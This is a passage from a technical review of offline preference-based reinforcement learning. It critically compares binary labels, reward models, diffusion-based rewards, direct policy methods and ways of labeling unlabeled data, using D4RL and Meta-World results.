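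With all the clips, binary labels scored higher than the reward model by 48.8 points on the half-cheetah and 28.5 on the hopper, a total of 77 points. In the last version, their total lead across all nine datasets is 81 points. If the scores on these two datasets are similar in both versions, the other seven together add almost nothing to the lead.

Binary labels can match true rewards on the half-cheetah's medium-expert data because those data are an equal mixture of mediocre and expert behavior, and the learner mainly needs to distinguish the two. Suppose an expert clip always beats a mediocre one and wins half its comparisons with other expert clips. A random opponent is equally likely to be either kind, so the expert clip's label averages +0.5. By the same reasoning, a mediocre clip's label averages −0.5. The hopper's medium-replay data come from many policies of different quality, and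 there binary labels reached less than half the score of true rewards.

The first version also reports results for other learners on the half-cheetah medium-expert data. Binary labels scored lower than true rewards with IQL (85.4 against 91.3) but higher with COMBO (100.0 against 97.8).

Xu and colleagues then drew ten verdicts for each pair of clips instead of one. They chose labels that made the predicted probability match the share of verdicts each clip won, and added a penalty so that only one set of labels would fit best. Unlike using binary labels, this requires knowing the function that connects rewards with preferences. The scores were 90.8 on the half-cheetah and 31.1 on the hopper, compared with 91.9 and 32.0 with single verdicts. The half-cheetah score had little room to improve, but the hopper score was 46 points below the score with true rewards, so noise in individual verdicts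 was probably not the main obstacle on that dataset.

In the appendix, Xu and colleagues find that binary labels work about equally well on data with and without overlapping clips. Their wording there implies that the main experiments used overlapping clips, although they write in the main text that they mostly consider data without overlap.

### Fit, scale and the strength of the baseline

Xu and colleagues say binary labels win because they represent the preferences more accurately than a reward model's output does. But when the comparisons don't overlap, a sufficiently flexible reward model with the same output limits would fit the preferences best by outputting those same labels. Any difference in score must then come from how they fitted the model, such as the network's design, the length of training or the range of its outputs.

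The reported *reward gap*, the average difference between the rewards of chosen and rejected steps, was 1.58 to 1.93 for binary labels and 0.31 to 0.42 for the reward model. Binary labels without overlap would have a gap of exactly 2, so the smaller gaps reported for them fit the appendix's description of the data.

Most of the fivefold difference in the average gap is probably a difference of scale, so the wider gap doesn't mean that binary labels are much more accurate. A gap of 0.31 per step adds up to 6.2 over 20 steps, and the Bradley-Terry model then gives the chosen clip a probability of 99.8%. Widening the gap to 1.58 per step lowers the loss for a typical pair by only 0.002. The average can still hide some pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

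The scale of the reward labels affects the policy that a pessimistic learner produces. Suppose a dataset for a one-step task contains two actions equally often, and IQL is trained on it with β = 3. If the actions' rewards differ by 1.8, IQL weights the better action 221 times as strongly as the other, and the policy chooses it 99.5% of the time. If they differ by 0.36, the ratio is 2.9 and the policy chooses the better action 75% of the time, even though the labels still rank the actions correctly. If all rewards are divided by five, CQL's penalty on untried actions keeps the same weight, so it has more influence relative to the rewards.

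One could test this by multiplying the reward model's outputs by five and training again. If the policy then did as well as with binary labels, scale would explain the difference. A measure of the rewards' accuracy should also not depend on scale. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses the Pearson correlation between inferred and true rewards, which doesn't change if one multiplies all the inferred rewards by five. It also reports the scores of policies trained on the inferred rewards, next to scores for IQL with true rewards.

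Both baselines also scored much higher in other experiments. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to label whole D4RL datasets. On the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, where the reward model of Xu and colleagues scored 43.1, a plain network scored 59.5 with CQL and 91.5 with IQL. A transformer, which can take earlier steps into account, reached 91.5 even with CQL. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the plain network scored 2.3 with CQL and 91.7 with IQL. The table comparing *DPR*'s method with IPL gives IPL scores of 87 and 73.6 on these two datasets, where Xu and colleagues report 35.4 and 8.6.

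These figures aren't directly comparable. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, people judged clips of 200 steps, and the policies trained on far more recordings. Still, a reward model clearly can do as well on the half-cheetah data as binary labels did. Its score of 43.1 is close to what most methods achieve on the half-cheetah's medium data, so the learner in the first version's experiment may have learned only the mediocre half of the recorded behavior.

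No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison so far. Pang and colleagues compare against two kinds of reward model and several methods designed for preferences, but not against binary labels.

### A step classifier trained on human verdicts

The method that Pang and colleagues propose, diffusion preference-based reward (DPR), is nevertheless a close relative of binary labeling. It trains a model to tell the steps of chosen clips from those of rejected clips. The model is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from data and is best known from image generators. It works as follows:

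1. Training adds random noise ε to a state-action pair, and the network predicts the noise.
2. The score D = exp(−‖ε − ε̂‖²) measures how good the prediction ε̂ is. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and close to 0 for a bad one.
3. Training raises log D on every step of a chosen clip and log(1 − D) on every step of a rejected one.
4. The finished model gives any state-action pair the reward −log(1 − D), averaged over ten noise levels.

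If 70% of similar steps come from chosen clips, the best value for D is 0.7 and the reward is 1.20. Averaging binary labels over the same steps gives 0.4. At 30%, the reward is 0.36 and the average label is −0.4. A perfectly fitted DPR model would therefore rank steps in the same order as averaged binary labels. Like the classifiers of Sun and colleagues, it ignores which clips were compared with each other.

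Pang and colleagues point out that a chosen clip may be worse than a rejected clip from another pair. Their conditional version, C-DPR, gives the network a second input that labels a step as preferred or not, and compares how well the network predicts the noise under each label. If the scores are 0.6 for preferred and 0.2 for not preferred, the new D is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. C-DPR still learns from each step separately, without using the opposing clip, so it can't recover the order of clips across pairs.

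The tests used crowd-sourced human preferences from Uni-RLHF, which adds preference labels to D4RL. Each score is the mean of five training runs. The averages below cover the same nine combinations of body and data as Xu and colleagues' experiment. TD3+BC is an offline algorithm that adds an imitation term to keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

| Learner | Plain reward model | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
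|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| IQL | 72.4 | 75.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| TD3+BC | 45.9 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |

(These are averages of the nine published scores. The paper prints 71.5 for the transformer with IQL, which makes DPR's lead look more than twice as large.)

On six tasks for a simulated hand, IQL averaged 20.2 with the plain model and 29.0 with C-DPR. Most of that difference comes from one pen-turning dataset, where the score rose from 57.2 to 88.3. With CQL and TD3+BC, every method averaged below 7 on these tasks.

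DPR changes both the training loss and the type of network, so one can't credit its advantage to either change alone. Pang and colleagues write that it is unclear why DPR outperforms the Bradley-Terry approach. Training a plain network on the step-by-step loss would help identify the reason.

Another possible reason is that comparisons don't determine the constant added to every reward. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a hopper or walker always gains by staying upright for another step. A Bradley-Terry model's rewards could just as well be negative on average. The half-cheetah can't fall, so the sign shouldn't matter there. DPR's lead over the plain model was larger for the two bodies that can fall. With CQL, it was 12 points on the half-cheetah data and 29 on the hopper and walker data. The corresponding leads were 1 and 9 points with IQL, and 9 and 46 with TD3+BC.

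The experiments with fewer comparisons also support this conclusion. On the hopper's medium data with IQL, DPR scored 72.5 with two pairs of clips and 74.5 with 2,000, while the plain reward model scored 53.8 with the full preference dataset. Two comparisons can hardly tell a model more about good hopping than 2,000 can, so much of DPR's advantage on this dataset must come from something other than people's preferences. The preferences did matter on other datasets. On the hopper's medium-replay data, DPR scored 33.9 with two pairs, 78.3 with 50 and 87.5 with 2,000.

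DPR's average scores over all nine datasets were 64.8, 76.9 and 78.7 with these three amounts. C-DPR scored slightly higher with 50 pairs (81.3) than with 2,000 (79.3). Pang and colleagues suggest that unclear human judgments can mislead the model.

### The same rewards on new behavior

All the scores so far come from rewards for recorded steps. Pang and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies online with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which tries out actions in the simulator. PPO constantly reaches situations that nobody recorded, where no person corrects the rewards, so this experiment directly tests how well the reward models extrapolate. The comparison by Xu and colleagues has no such test. The figures below are unscaled returns for models fitted to preferences on medium-expert data.

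| Body | Plain reward model | DPR | C-DPR | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −2,570 | −184 | −670 | 1,819 |
| Hopper | 888 | 2,725 | 2,239 | 1,316 |
| Walker | −6 | 987 | 1,038 | 1,927 |

On the walker's medium-expert data, a plain reward model led to an above-expert offline score of 109 with IQL. Online, the same kind of model led to a return of −6. Evidently, a reward model can label recorded steps well enough for offline training even if it is useless for new steps. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* attributes reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward, to state-action pairs that the dataset doesn't support. In the offline experiments, IQL avoids most of these pairs because it imitates recorded actions.

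DPR did better online, but its walker may not have learned to walk. Its returns with models fitted to the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data were 1,030, 1,016 and 987, with spreads of less than 30. The simulator gives one point for every step the walker stays upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A walker that stood still for the whole episode would score about 1,000, and a reward that is always positive would be expected to produce that behavior.

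### Better comparisons and more tolerant learners

Choosing more informative comparisons can also improve a reward model's labels. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (LiRE) builds a ranked list by binary search, generates preference pairs from the list and fits a reward model to them. In the robot laboratory, 49 comparisons are enough to rank 16 clips this way. The list implies a preference label for each of the 120 possible pairs, whereas splitting 100 clips into 50 separate pairs and comparing each pair gives only 50 labels.

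LiRE's verdicts would show the laboratory how clips from different pairs compare, which binary labels can't, but they would cover fewer movements. The implied verdicts also depend on one another. If the annotator gets the first comparison of a search wrong, the new clip ends up in the wrong half of the list, and many of the implied verdicts are wrong.

Another approach is to make the policy learner less sensitive to bad labels. *OPRIDE* (2026) labels recordings with a learned reward function and then adjusts the discount factor γ to reduce the effect of noise. If every reward is 0.1 too high, the value of a long future is 10 too high with γ = 0.99, but only 1 too high with γ = 0.9. However, a lower γ also makes the agent give less weight to distant consequences.

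*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses errors that arise when a learner joins parts of different recordings. In its example, some recordings contain a good path from state 1 through state 3 to state 5, and others include the steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 5. If the reward model overrates the steps through state 4, a value learner joins them into a path that appears in no recording and chooses it over the good path. A learner that imitates whole recordings with high estimated returns takes the good path. The paper's method, DTR, uses the returns of whole recordings to restrain the value learner.

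In tests by Pang and colleagues, DTR averaged 81.5 over the nine datasets with labels from a plain reward model and 82.5 with labels from C-DPR. With CQL, the same change of labels raised the average by 25 points. A learner designed for imperfect labels can therefore nearly eliminate the difference between labelers, and a large win for one labeler may depend heavily on the choice of learner. The reward model's 43.1 in Xu and colleagues' experiment may also depend heavily on that choice.

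### Learning without separate rewards

IPL, which performed worst in that experiment, comes from Hejna and Sadigh (2023). It relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, the value function Q contains all the information in the reward function. IPL calculates each step's reward from Q by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the step's value. It then puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts Q until the formula fits the preferences, so it needs no separate reward network.

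Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL is competitive with transformer reward models while using fewer parameters and settings. The results that Pang and colleagues list for published competitors on six D4RL datasets only roughly support the claim that IPL is competitive. IPL averages 74.4, compared with 77.8 for a transformer reward model and 83.6 for DPR with IQL. The gap between IPL and the transformer reward model is far smaller than the gap between IPL and the reward model in the totals of Xu and colleagues.

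Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, also fit a value function directly to preferences. Their method, PVO, minimizes a *value alignment loss*, which measures how inconsistent the value function is with the preferences. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is again the acceptable shortfall. They report that PVO consistently outperforms strong baselines in continuous control. They also report that learning from preferences improves substantially when the value alignment loss replaces the usual loss, which compares a step's value with its reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

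*Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) goes a step further and removes the value function as well. It trains the policy directly on the verdicts, much as direct preference optimization (DPO) does for language models. In place of a clip's total reward, CPL uses the sum of

γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action at step t, and α is a constant. The policy fits the verdicts when it makes the actions in chosen clips more probable than those in rejected clips. Suppose α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. If the policy gives every action in a chosen 20-step clip a probability of 0.5 and every action in the rejected clip 0.25, the sums are −1.39 and −2.77, and the predicted probability of the verdict is 80%.

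A flaw of this formula is that halving all these probabilities leaves the difference, and so the fit, unchanged. The policy could therefore shift probability to actions that appear in neither clip. CPL counteracts this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a factor λ. With λ = 0.5, the prediction in the example is 50%, and halving all the probabilities lowers it to 33%. Training therefore favors keeping the actions of chosen clips probable, which is a form of pessimism.

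*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines CPL with an artificial annotator. Its system, PLARE, shows Google's Gemini model three images from each of two clips, along with a description of the task. Gemini describes and compares the clips, then gives a judgment. The team left out the reward model, arguing that its errors pass into the value function and then into the policy, and that Gemini's mistaken judgments make this worse.

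For each of four Meta-World tasks, PLARE collected 10,000 preference labels, which took about ten hours. The labels compared recordings of 2,500 attempts, about half of them successful. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four training runs. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, also uses a vision-language model as the annotator but fits a reward model to the labels.

| Task | Imitation | RL-VLM-F (reward model) | PLARE | CPL with correct verdicts |
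|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep into | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate slide | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door open | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 51.9 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

The imitation scores give a lower reference point, which the experiment of Xu and colleagues lacks. PLARE closes 69% of the gap between imitation and CPL trained on correct verdicts, and RL-VLM-F closes 37%. More than half of PLARE's total lead over RL-VLM-F comes from the drawer task, and the two score about the same on the sweeping task. Luu and colleagues also report the best average over a window of eight checkpoints, which is more favorable than reporting the final checkpoint.

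Besides the reward model, the two methods differ in what they show the annotator. RL-VLM-F was designed for comparisons of single images, while PLARE shows the beginning, middle and end of each clip. Luu and colleagues made that change because a single image doesn't show enough of what the robot did, so part of PLARE's lead may come from better preference labels.

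## Experiments in which most recorded data have no feedback

In the robot laboratory, 900 of the 1,000 clips are not in any comparison. Their steps are recorded, so the engineers don't have to guess rewards for unseen actions, but they need a rule for labeling these steps using the feedback on the other 100 clips. Researchers have tried giving steps without feedback a reward of zero, predicting their rewards, lowering uncertain predictions, and spreading known rewards to similar steps. Most of these experiments start with true rewards for a small set of steps. The laboratory's problem is harder because comparisons don't determine what constant to add to every reward or how much each step contributed to a clip's total.

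### Zeros for every unlabeled step

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes the simplest rule, unlabeled data sharing (UDS). UDS keeps the known rewards and gives every other step the lowest reward the task allows, which is zero after the reward scale is shifted. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on the combined data.

A step labeled with zero reward can still have a high value, because its value includes discounted rewards from later steps. Suppose a labeled recording leads from a junction in a maze to the exit in three steps, and only the last step earns a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.9, the junction has a value of 0.81. An unlabeled recording contains a step from a distant corridor to the junction. With a reward of zero, this step has a value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, so the learner can tell that it is a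 good move. The unlabeled recording shows how the maze is connected, which the learner can use without a reward label.

Giving unlabeled records a reward of zero can change how policies rank when the share of unlabeled records differs between state-action pairs. Let f be the share of a pair's records that have their true reward r. The pair's average reward in the combined data is then f · r. If f is 0.1 for every pair, all rewards shrink to a tenth and the ranking stays the same. But suppose action a is worth 1 and has 10 labeled and 90 unlabeled records, while action b is worth 0.5 and has 10 of each. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.25, so the learner chooses b, the worse action.

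Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

return of the learned policy ≥ return of the data − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement.

The "return of the data" is that of the policy that would produce the combined dataset. The other three terms work as follows:

- The *reward bias* is the amount by which wrong rewards make the learner overrate its improvement on the data. In the example with a and b, switching to b appears to raise the average reward from 0.125 to 0.25. In fact it lowers the average from 0.92 to 0.5, so the bias is 0.54.
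- The *sampling error* comes from having few records of each state, and it shrinks with the square root of their number.
- The *policy improvement* is what the offline algorithm gains over the data, judged by the data's own labels.

Adding unlabeled data lowers the sampling error but may raise the bias. This trade-off tends to be favorable in long tasks, because the sampling error grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and the bias only with 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100. The trade-off is also favorable when the labeled steps are a random sample of the dataset, since f is then about the same everywhere.

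### Zeros compared with predicted rewards

The obvious alternative is to train a network on the labeled steps to predict the rewards of the other steps. Yu and colleagues ran both methods with CQL. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze and gets a reward only near the goal. The labeled AntMaze data were 10,000 steps from an expert. The Meta-World figures are success rates in percent.

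| Task | Labeled data only | Reward predictor | Zeros (UDS) | True rewards for all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Meta-World, open door | 14.5 | 0.0 | 51.9 | 34.3 |
| Meta-World, open drawer | 16.0 | 13.3 | 61.8 | 55.1 |
| Meta-World, close drawer | 99.0 | 50.3 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Meta-World, close door | 4.0 | 99.3 | 12.3 | 48.3 |
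| Meta-World, average | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

In both mazes, using the predictor did worse than discarding the unlabeled data. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor could not generalize from so few labels. AntMaze also suits zero labels especially well, because almost every step there has a true reward of zero, even in a recording that reaches the goal. When the team trained on several AntMaze goals at once, the advantage of zero labels over using only labeled data shrank, with scores of 26.5 against 21.6 in the medium maze and 14.2 against 13.3 in the large one.

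They also give a theoretical reason to distrust predicted rewards. Suppose actions x and y both have a true reward of 0.5 and occur equally often in the data, and a predictor assigns 0.8 to x and 0.2 to y. Its errors cancel out over the data, but the policy picks x. The predicted improvement over the data's average reward is 0.3, but there is no actual improvement. Because a policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted rewards, it disproportionately chooses those the predictor overestimated. Labels of zero can't cause this problem because they are never too high.

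Yu and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and it doesn't guarantee that zeros do better. A zero can make a good action look worse than a mediocre one, as the example with a and b shows. The main exception to the average lead for zeros is the door-closing task, where the predictor succeeded in 99.3% of attempts and UDS in 12.3%. Without that task, the Meta-World averages would be 71% for zeros and 21% for the predictor, so the size of the lead depends on the choice of tasks.

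The hopper experiments vary the quality of the labeled and unlabeled data. In each row below, 10,000 steps had true rewards and about a million did not. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zeros | Zeros, selected steps | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
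| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Adding data labeled with zero reward helped in five of the seven cases. Yu and colleagues write that it also helped with expert and medium data, but their table shows the score falling from 77.1 to 64.8. The zero labels didn't cause that drop, because true rewards led to almost the same score. With medium and random data, the labels clearly were the problem, since zeros lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9 while true rewards raised it to 38.9. Yu and colleagues explain that the random data in this case didn't show good behavior and added little missing coverage.

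In the last row, the learner came close to expert performance even though it saw true rewards only for random actions and zeros for everything the expert did. This is probably because 99% of its data came from the expert, and a pessimistic learner stays near its data. Li and colleagues' results with wrong rewards on whole datasets suggest the same explanation. Plain imitation might have done just as well, but the comparison doesn't include it.

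The column of selected steps refers to *conservative data sharing* (CDS), an earlier method by some of the same researchers. CDS admits an unlabeled step only if the step's conservative value estimate is high enough compared with the values of labeled steps. In theory, the reward bias is smallest if the frequency of each pair is proportional to the square root of its frequency in the labeled data times its frequency under the learned policy, so a pair missing from either gets no weight. CDS only approximates this weighting, but it improved on plain zeros in six of the seven cases.

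Choosing which unlabeled steps to add can matter more than labeling their rewards correctly. On ten tasks in which a robot lifts or places objects using only camera images, training on labeled data alone gave an average success rate of 60.8%. Adding all the unlabeled data gave 67.3% with rewards set to zero and 66.4% with true rewards. Adding only selected steps raised these rates by about eight points, to 75.0% and 74.8%, so true rewards had no measurable benefit over zeros in either case.

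### Predictions with a penalty for uncertainty

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called provable data sharing (PDS). It predicts rewards but subtracts an amount that depends on their uncertainty. In the version they analyze, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features φ, and a regression on the labeled steps estimates the weights θ̂. An unlabeled step then gets the reward

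max(φᵀθ̂ − α · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), 0),

where the matrix Λ adds up the features of all labeled steps and α sets the strength of the penalty. If each kind of step has its own feature and n labeled records, the square root is 1/√(n + 1) in the paper's standard setting. With α = 1, a prediction of 0.8 falls to 0.7 if it rests on 99 labeled records, and to 0.3 if it rests on three. A kind of step with no labeled records gets zero, just as in UDS.

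Unlabeled steps don't enter Λ, so recording more of them leaves the penalty unchanged. They contain information about how the environment responds to actions but none about rewards. The theorem about the learned policy has a separate term for each kind of information. With high probability, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

(2c · r_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(d³ζ₁ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + (4 · r_max / (1 − γ)) · √(d²ζ₂ / (N₀C₀)).

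Here N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled steps, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy. The largest possible reward is r_max, c is a constant, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are logarithmic factors. Suppose the laboratory knew the true rewards of its 2,000 compared steps, and both sets of clips covered the best policy equally well. Adding the other 18,000 steps would cut the term for the environment by 68% and leave the term for the rewards unchanged.

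Hu and colleagues contrast this with UDS, whose average reward error doesn't shrink as data accumulate. If 90% of the steps have no label and their true rewards average 0.5, labeling them zero gives an average error of 0.45 across all steps, however large the dataset. This objection to UDS is weaker than it sounds, because an average error of this size may only mean that all rewards have been scaled down by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies intact.

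Practical tasks rarely have known linear features, so the working version of PDS trains ten networks to predict the reward. It takes the lowest of the ten predictions and subtracts k times their standard deviation. The factor k grows with the gap between the average predicted rewards of the labeled and unlabeled data:

k = 25 · max(μ − μ̂, 0) / |μ|,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If labeled steps average μ = 2 and unlabeled steps μ̂ = 1.8, k is 2.5. A step with a lowest prediction of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 then gets a reward of 1.0. If the unlabeled steps average only 1, k rises to 12.5 and the same step gets zero. The rule has an obvious weakness. If the networks overrate the unlabeled data as a whole, k can fall to zero just when the penalty is needed most.

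Hu and colleagues tested all methods with IQL. The Meta-World row shows average returns on the same four door and drawer tasks. The experiments in the other rows used 50,000 labeled and 100,000 unlabeled steps.

| Labeled + unlabeled data | Zeros (UDS) | Plain predictor | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, four tasks | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |
| Hopper, expert + random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
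| Hopper, random + expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker, expert + random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker, random + expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

On Meta-World, the plain predictor beat zeros, the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found with CQL. In both studies, the predictor succeeded at closing the door and zeros failed, but their results differed for opening the door and the drawer. IQL also did better with the predictor than with zeros on all four AntMaze datasets that Hu and colleagues tried, averaging 29 against 13. PDS averaged 41 on these datasets, and zeros with selected steps averaged 38. Whether zeros are better than predictions therefore seems to depend on the policy learner as well as the data.

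The disagreement is especially clear when the labeled data are random and the unlabeled data come from an expert. Giving the unlabeled steps zero reward led to a score of 95.9 on the hopper in one team's experiments and 4.3 in the other's. Labeled random steps made up only 1% of the first team's data but a third of the second's. IQL imitates the recorded actions with the highest estimated values. Only the random steps had any reward, so IQL probably learned to copy them in the second team's experiments.

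With random and expert data, PDS beat true rewards by 52 points on the hopper and 86 on the walker. Its labels can't be more accurate than the true rewards, so the scale of the rewards or some other interaction with IQL must be involved. The same factors could influence the comparison between PDS and the plain predictor.

Training details also mattered a lot. On the walker with expert and random data, a predictor trained for one pass over the labeled steps scored 2.9, and one trained for two passes scored 39.6. PDS scored 39.5 on that combination in the main results and 77.6 in the appendix. The appendix also has one fairly direct test of the penalty, in which an average of ten networks without a penalty scored 18.9 on the same combination.

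### Spreading rewards across a graph

Qu and colleagues use the unlabeled steps to form reward predictions, whereas a penalty corrects predictions that a network has already made. Their method, TRAIN, treats every recorded state-action pair as a node in a graph and gives each node a reward similar to those of its neighbors.

Which nodes count as neighbors depends on the task. When a robot carries a cup, the height of the cup may matter and the angle of the elbow may not. TRAIN therefore splits states and actions into parts and measures the distance between two nodes separately for each part. A function f with adjustable parameters combines these distances, and node j influences node i with a weight proportional to exp(−f). Each node's incoming weights add up to 1.

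To learn f, TRAIN predicts the reward of each labeled node from the other labeled nodes and reduces the squared error by gradient descent. It then repeats the update

R_U ← W_UU · R_U + W_UL · R_L

until the unknown rewards R_U stop changing. R_L holds the known rewards, W_UL the weights that unlabeled nodes give to labeled ones, and W_UU the weights that they give to one another. The final rewards are

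R_U = (I − W_UU)⁻¹ · W_UL · R_L,

where I is the identity matrix.

For example, take two labeled nodes with rewards of 1 and 0 and two unlabeled nodes, x and y. Node x gives a weight of 0.6 to the node with reward 1, 0.1 to the node with reward 0, and 0.3 to y. Node y gives them 0.1 and 0.6, and 0.3 to x. The final rewards must satisfy

x = 0.6 + 0.3y and y = 0.1 + 0.3x,

which gives x ≈ 0.69 and y ≈ 0.31. If both start at zero, the updates produce 0.60 and 0.10, then 0.63 and 0.28, then 0.68 and 0.29, and soon settle. Without the link between them, and with the other weights scaled up to add to 1, x would get 0.86 and y 0.14. The link pulls the two rewards together because it treats the nodes as partly similar.

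The repeated updates converge because every unlabeled node gives some weight to labeled nodes. Qu and colleagues argue that it's enough for all entries of W_UU to be below 1, but three nodes that give one another weights of one half meet that condition, and their final values still depend on their starting values. The weight on labeled nodes also makes each inferred reward a weighted average of known rewards. In the example, x is 69% of the first known reward and 31% of the second. An inferred reward can therefore never be higher than the highest known one. Qu and colleagues state the opposite, but their illustration varies the two matrices independently, which isn't possible when weights must add up to 1. This limit protects against extreme overestimates, but it also prevents TRAIN from identifying a recording as better than everything in the labeled set.

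The tests covered 41 Meta-World tasks, each with one or two million recorded steps, of which a random 10% to 20% had true rewards. A graph of a million nodes would need a trillion weights, so the team split the data into slices. Even a slice of 40,000 steps took almost 20 gigabytes of memory, and a step's reward can be inferred only from steps in the same slice. The team trained policies with critic-regularized regression (CRR), which imitates recorded actions selectively according to their estimated values.

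TRAIN had the highest average return on 36 tasks. UDS beat it on three tasks (pressing a button, closing a drawer and pressing a handle), and the semi-supervised method described below beat it on two reaching tasks, all by about 2% or less. Five of TRAIN's wins were by less than 1%, but on six tasks it more than doubled the best competing return. On one of those six, inserting a hand into a hole, TRAIN's return was 4,016, while no other method exceeded 443.

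Performance depended heavily on learning which parts of the state and action matter. Treating each state and each action as a single unit reduced the return from 4,532 to 1,034 for hammering and from 950 to 262 for a walking task.

The method that performed best on the two reaching tasks comes from a 2020 paper by Konyushkova and colleagues on semi-supervised reward learning. As Qu and colleagues describe it, people label the steps of some demonstrations. The method gives all other steps a provisional reward of zero, trains a reward function on both groups, and uses that function to relabel every step. Suppose 10 demonstrated steps with a reward of 1 look the same as 30 unlabeled steps. A function that minimizes squared error gives all 40 a reward of 0.25, while unlabeled steps that resemble no demonstrated success stay near zero. The function can therefore still rank the steps correctly,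 even though the provisional zeros are too low.

The experiment lacks the most obvious baseline, a network fitted only to the known rewards, which might do well with at least 100,000 labeled steps per task. The UDS scores also need an explanation, because the theory of Yu and colleagues predicts no reward bias when the labeled steps are a random sample. One possible explanation is that almost every step in a continuous task occurs only once, with either its full reward or zero, so the value network has to average over similar steps and may do this badly. The rewards are also five to ten times smaller on average, which changes how a learner weighs actions.

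### Whether a learned similarity is already a reward model

TRAIN trains its weights on known rewards and predicts rewards for steps that lack them. It therefore counts as reward modeling under Xu and colleagues' definition, although it learns a measure of similarity.

TRAIN still differs from a trained network in one practical way, which is that the reward it gives a step depends on the other unlabeled steps in the dataset. For example, y lowers the reward of x from 0.86 to 0.69. This helps if steps in the same dense region really have similar rewards, but it hurts if a small difference decides success, such as whether the cup lands just on the tray or just beside it.

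Similarity can also be measured between whole recordings. *Optimal transport* matches the steps of one recording with those of another so that the total distance between matched steps is as small as possible. Suppose a demonstration moves the cup through positions 0, 1 and 2, and an unlabeled recording moves it through 0.1, 1 and 3. The best matching pairs the steps in order, with distances of 0.1, 0 and 1. Using minus the distance as the reward gives −0.1, 0 and −1, so the last step gets the lowest reward. This method needs no trained reward network, but someone still has to choose a distance measure and a recording worth imitating. The preferred clip in a preference pair may not be worth imitating, because the annotator only said that it was better than one other clip.

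### A few comparisons and many uncompared clips

Labeling data with zeros and penalizing predicted rewards both rely on a known lowest reward. Comparisons don't provide one, so cutting off a reward model's predictions at zero would be arbitrary. The lowest binary label is −1, so applying the UDS rule to the laboratory's data would treat all 900 uncompared clips as rejected.

If the laboratory picked its 100 compared clips at random, the average labels would still rank the movements in the same order. A movement found in chosen clips 70% of the time would average −0.86, and one found in them 30% of the time would average −0.94. But nearly every average would be close to −1, so the arm would get a higher total reward by ending its task as early as possible.

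*Hindsight Preference Learning* (HPL), the method of Gao and colleagues, starts from comparisons and uses the unlabeled recordings for something other than similarity. It estimates from them how often an action leads to each outcome. It works in three stages:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs them from it, trains on the unlabeled recordings. It compresses the next k steps into a code z and learns which codes are likely after a given state and action.
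2. A reward function that takes the state, the action and z trains on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. To label an unlabeled step, HPL draws several likely codes for it and averages the rewards that the function returns.

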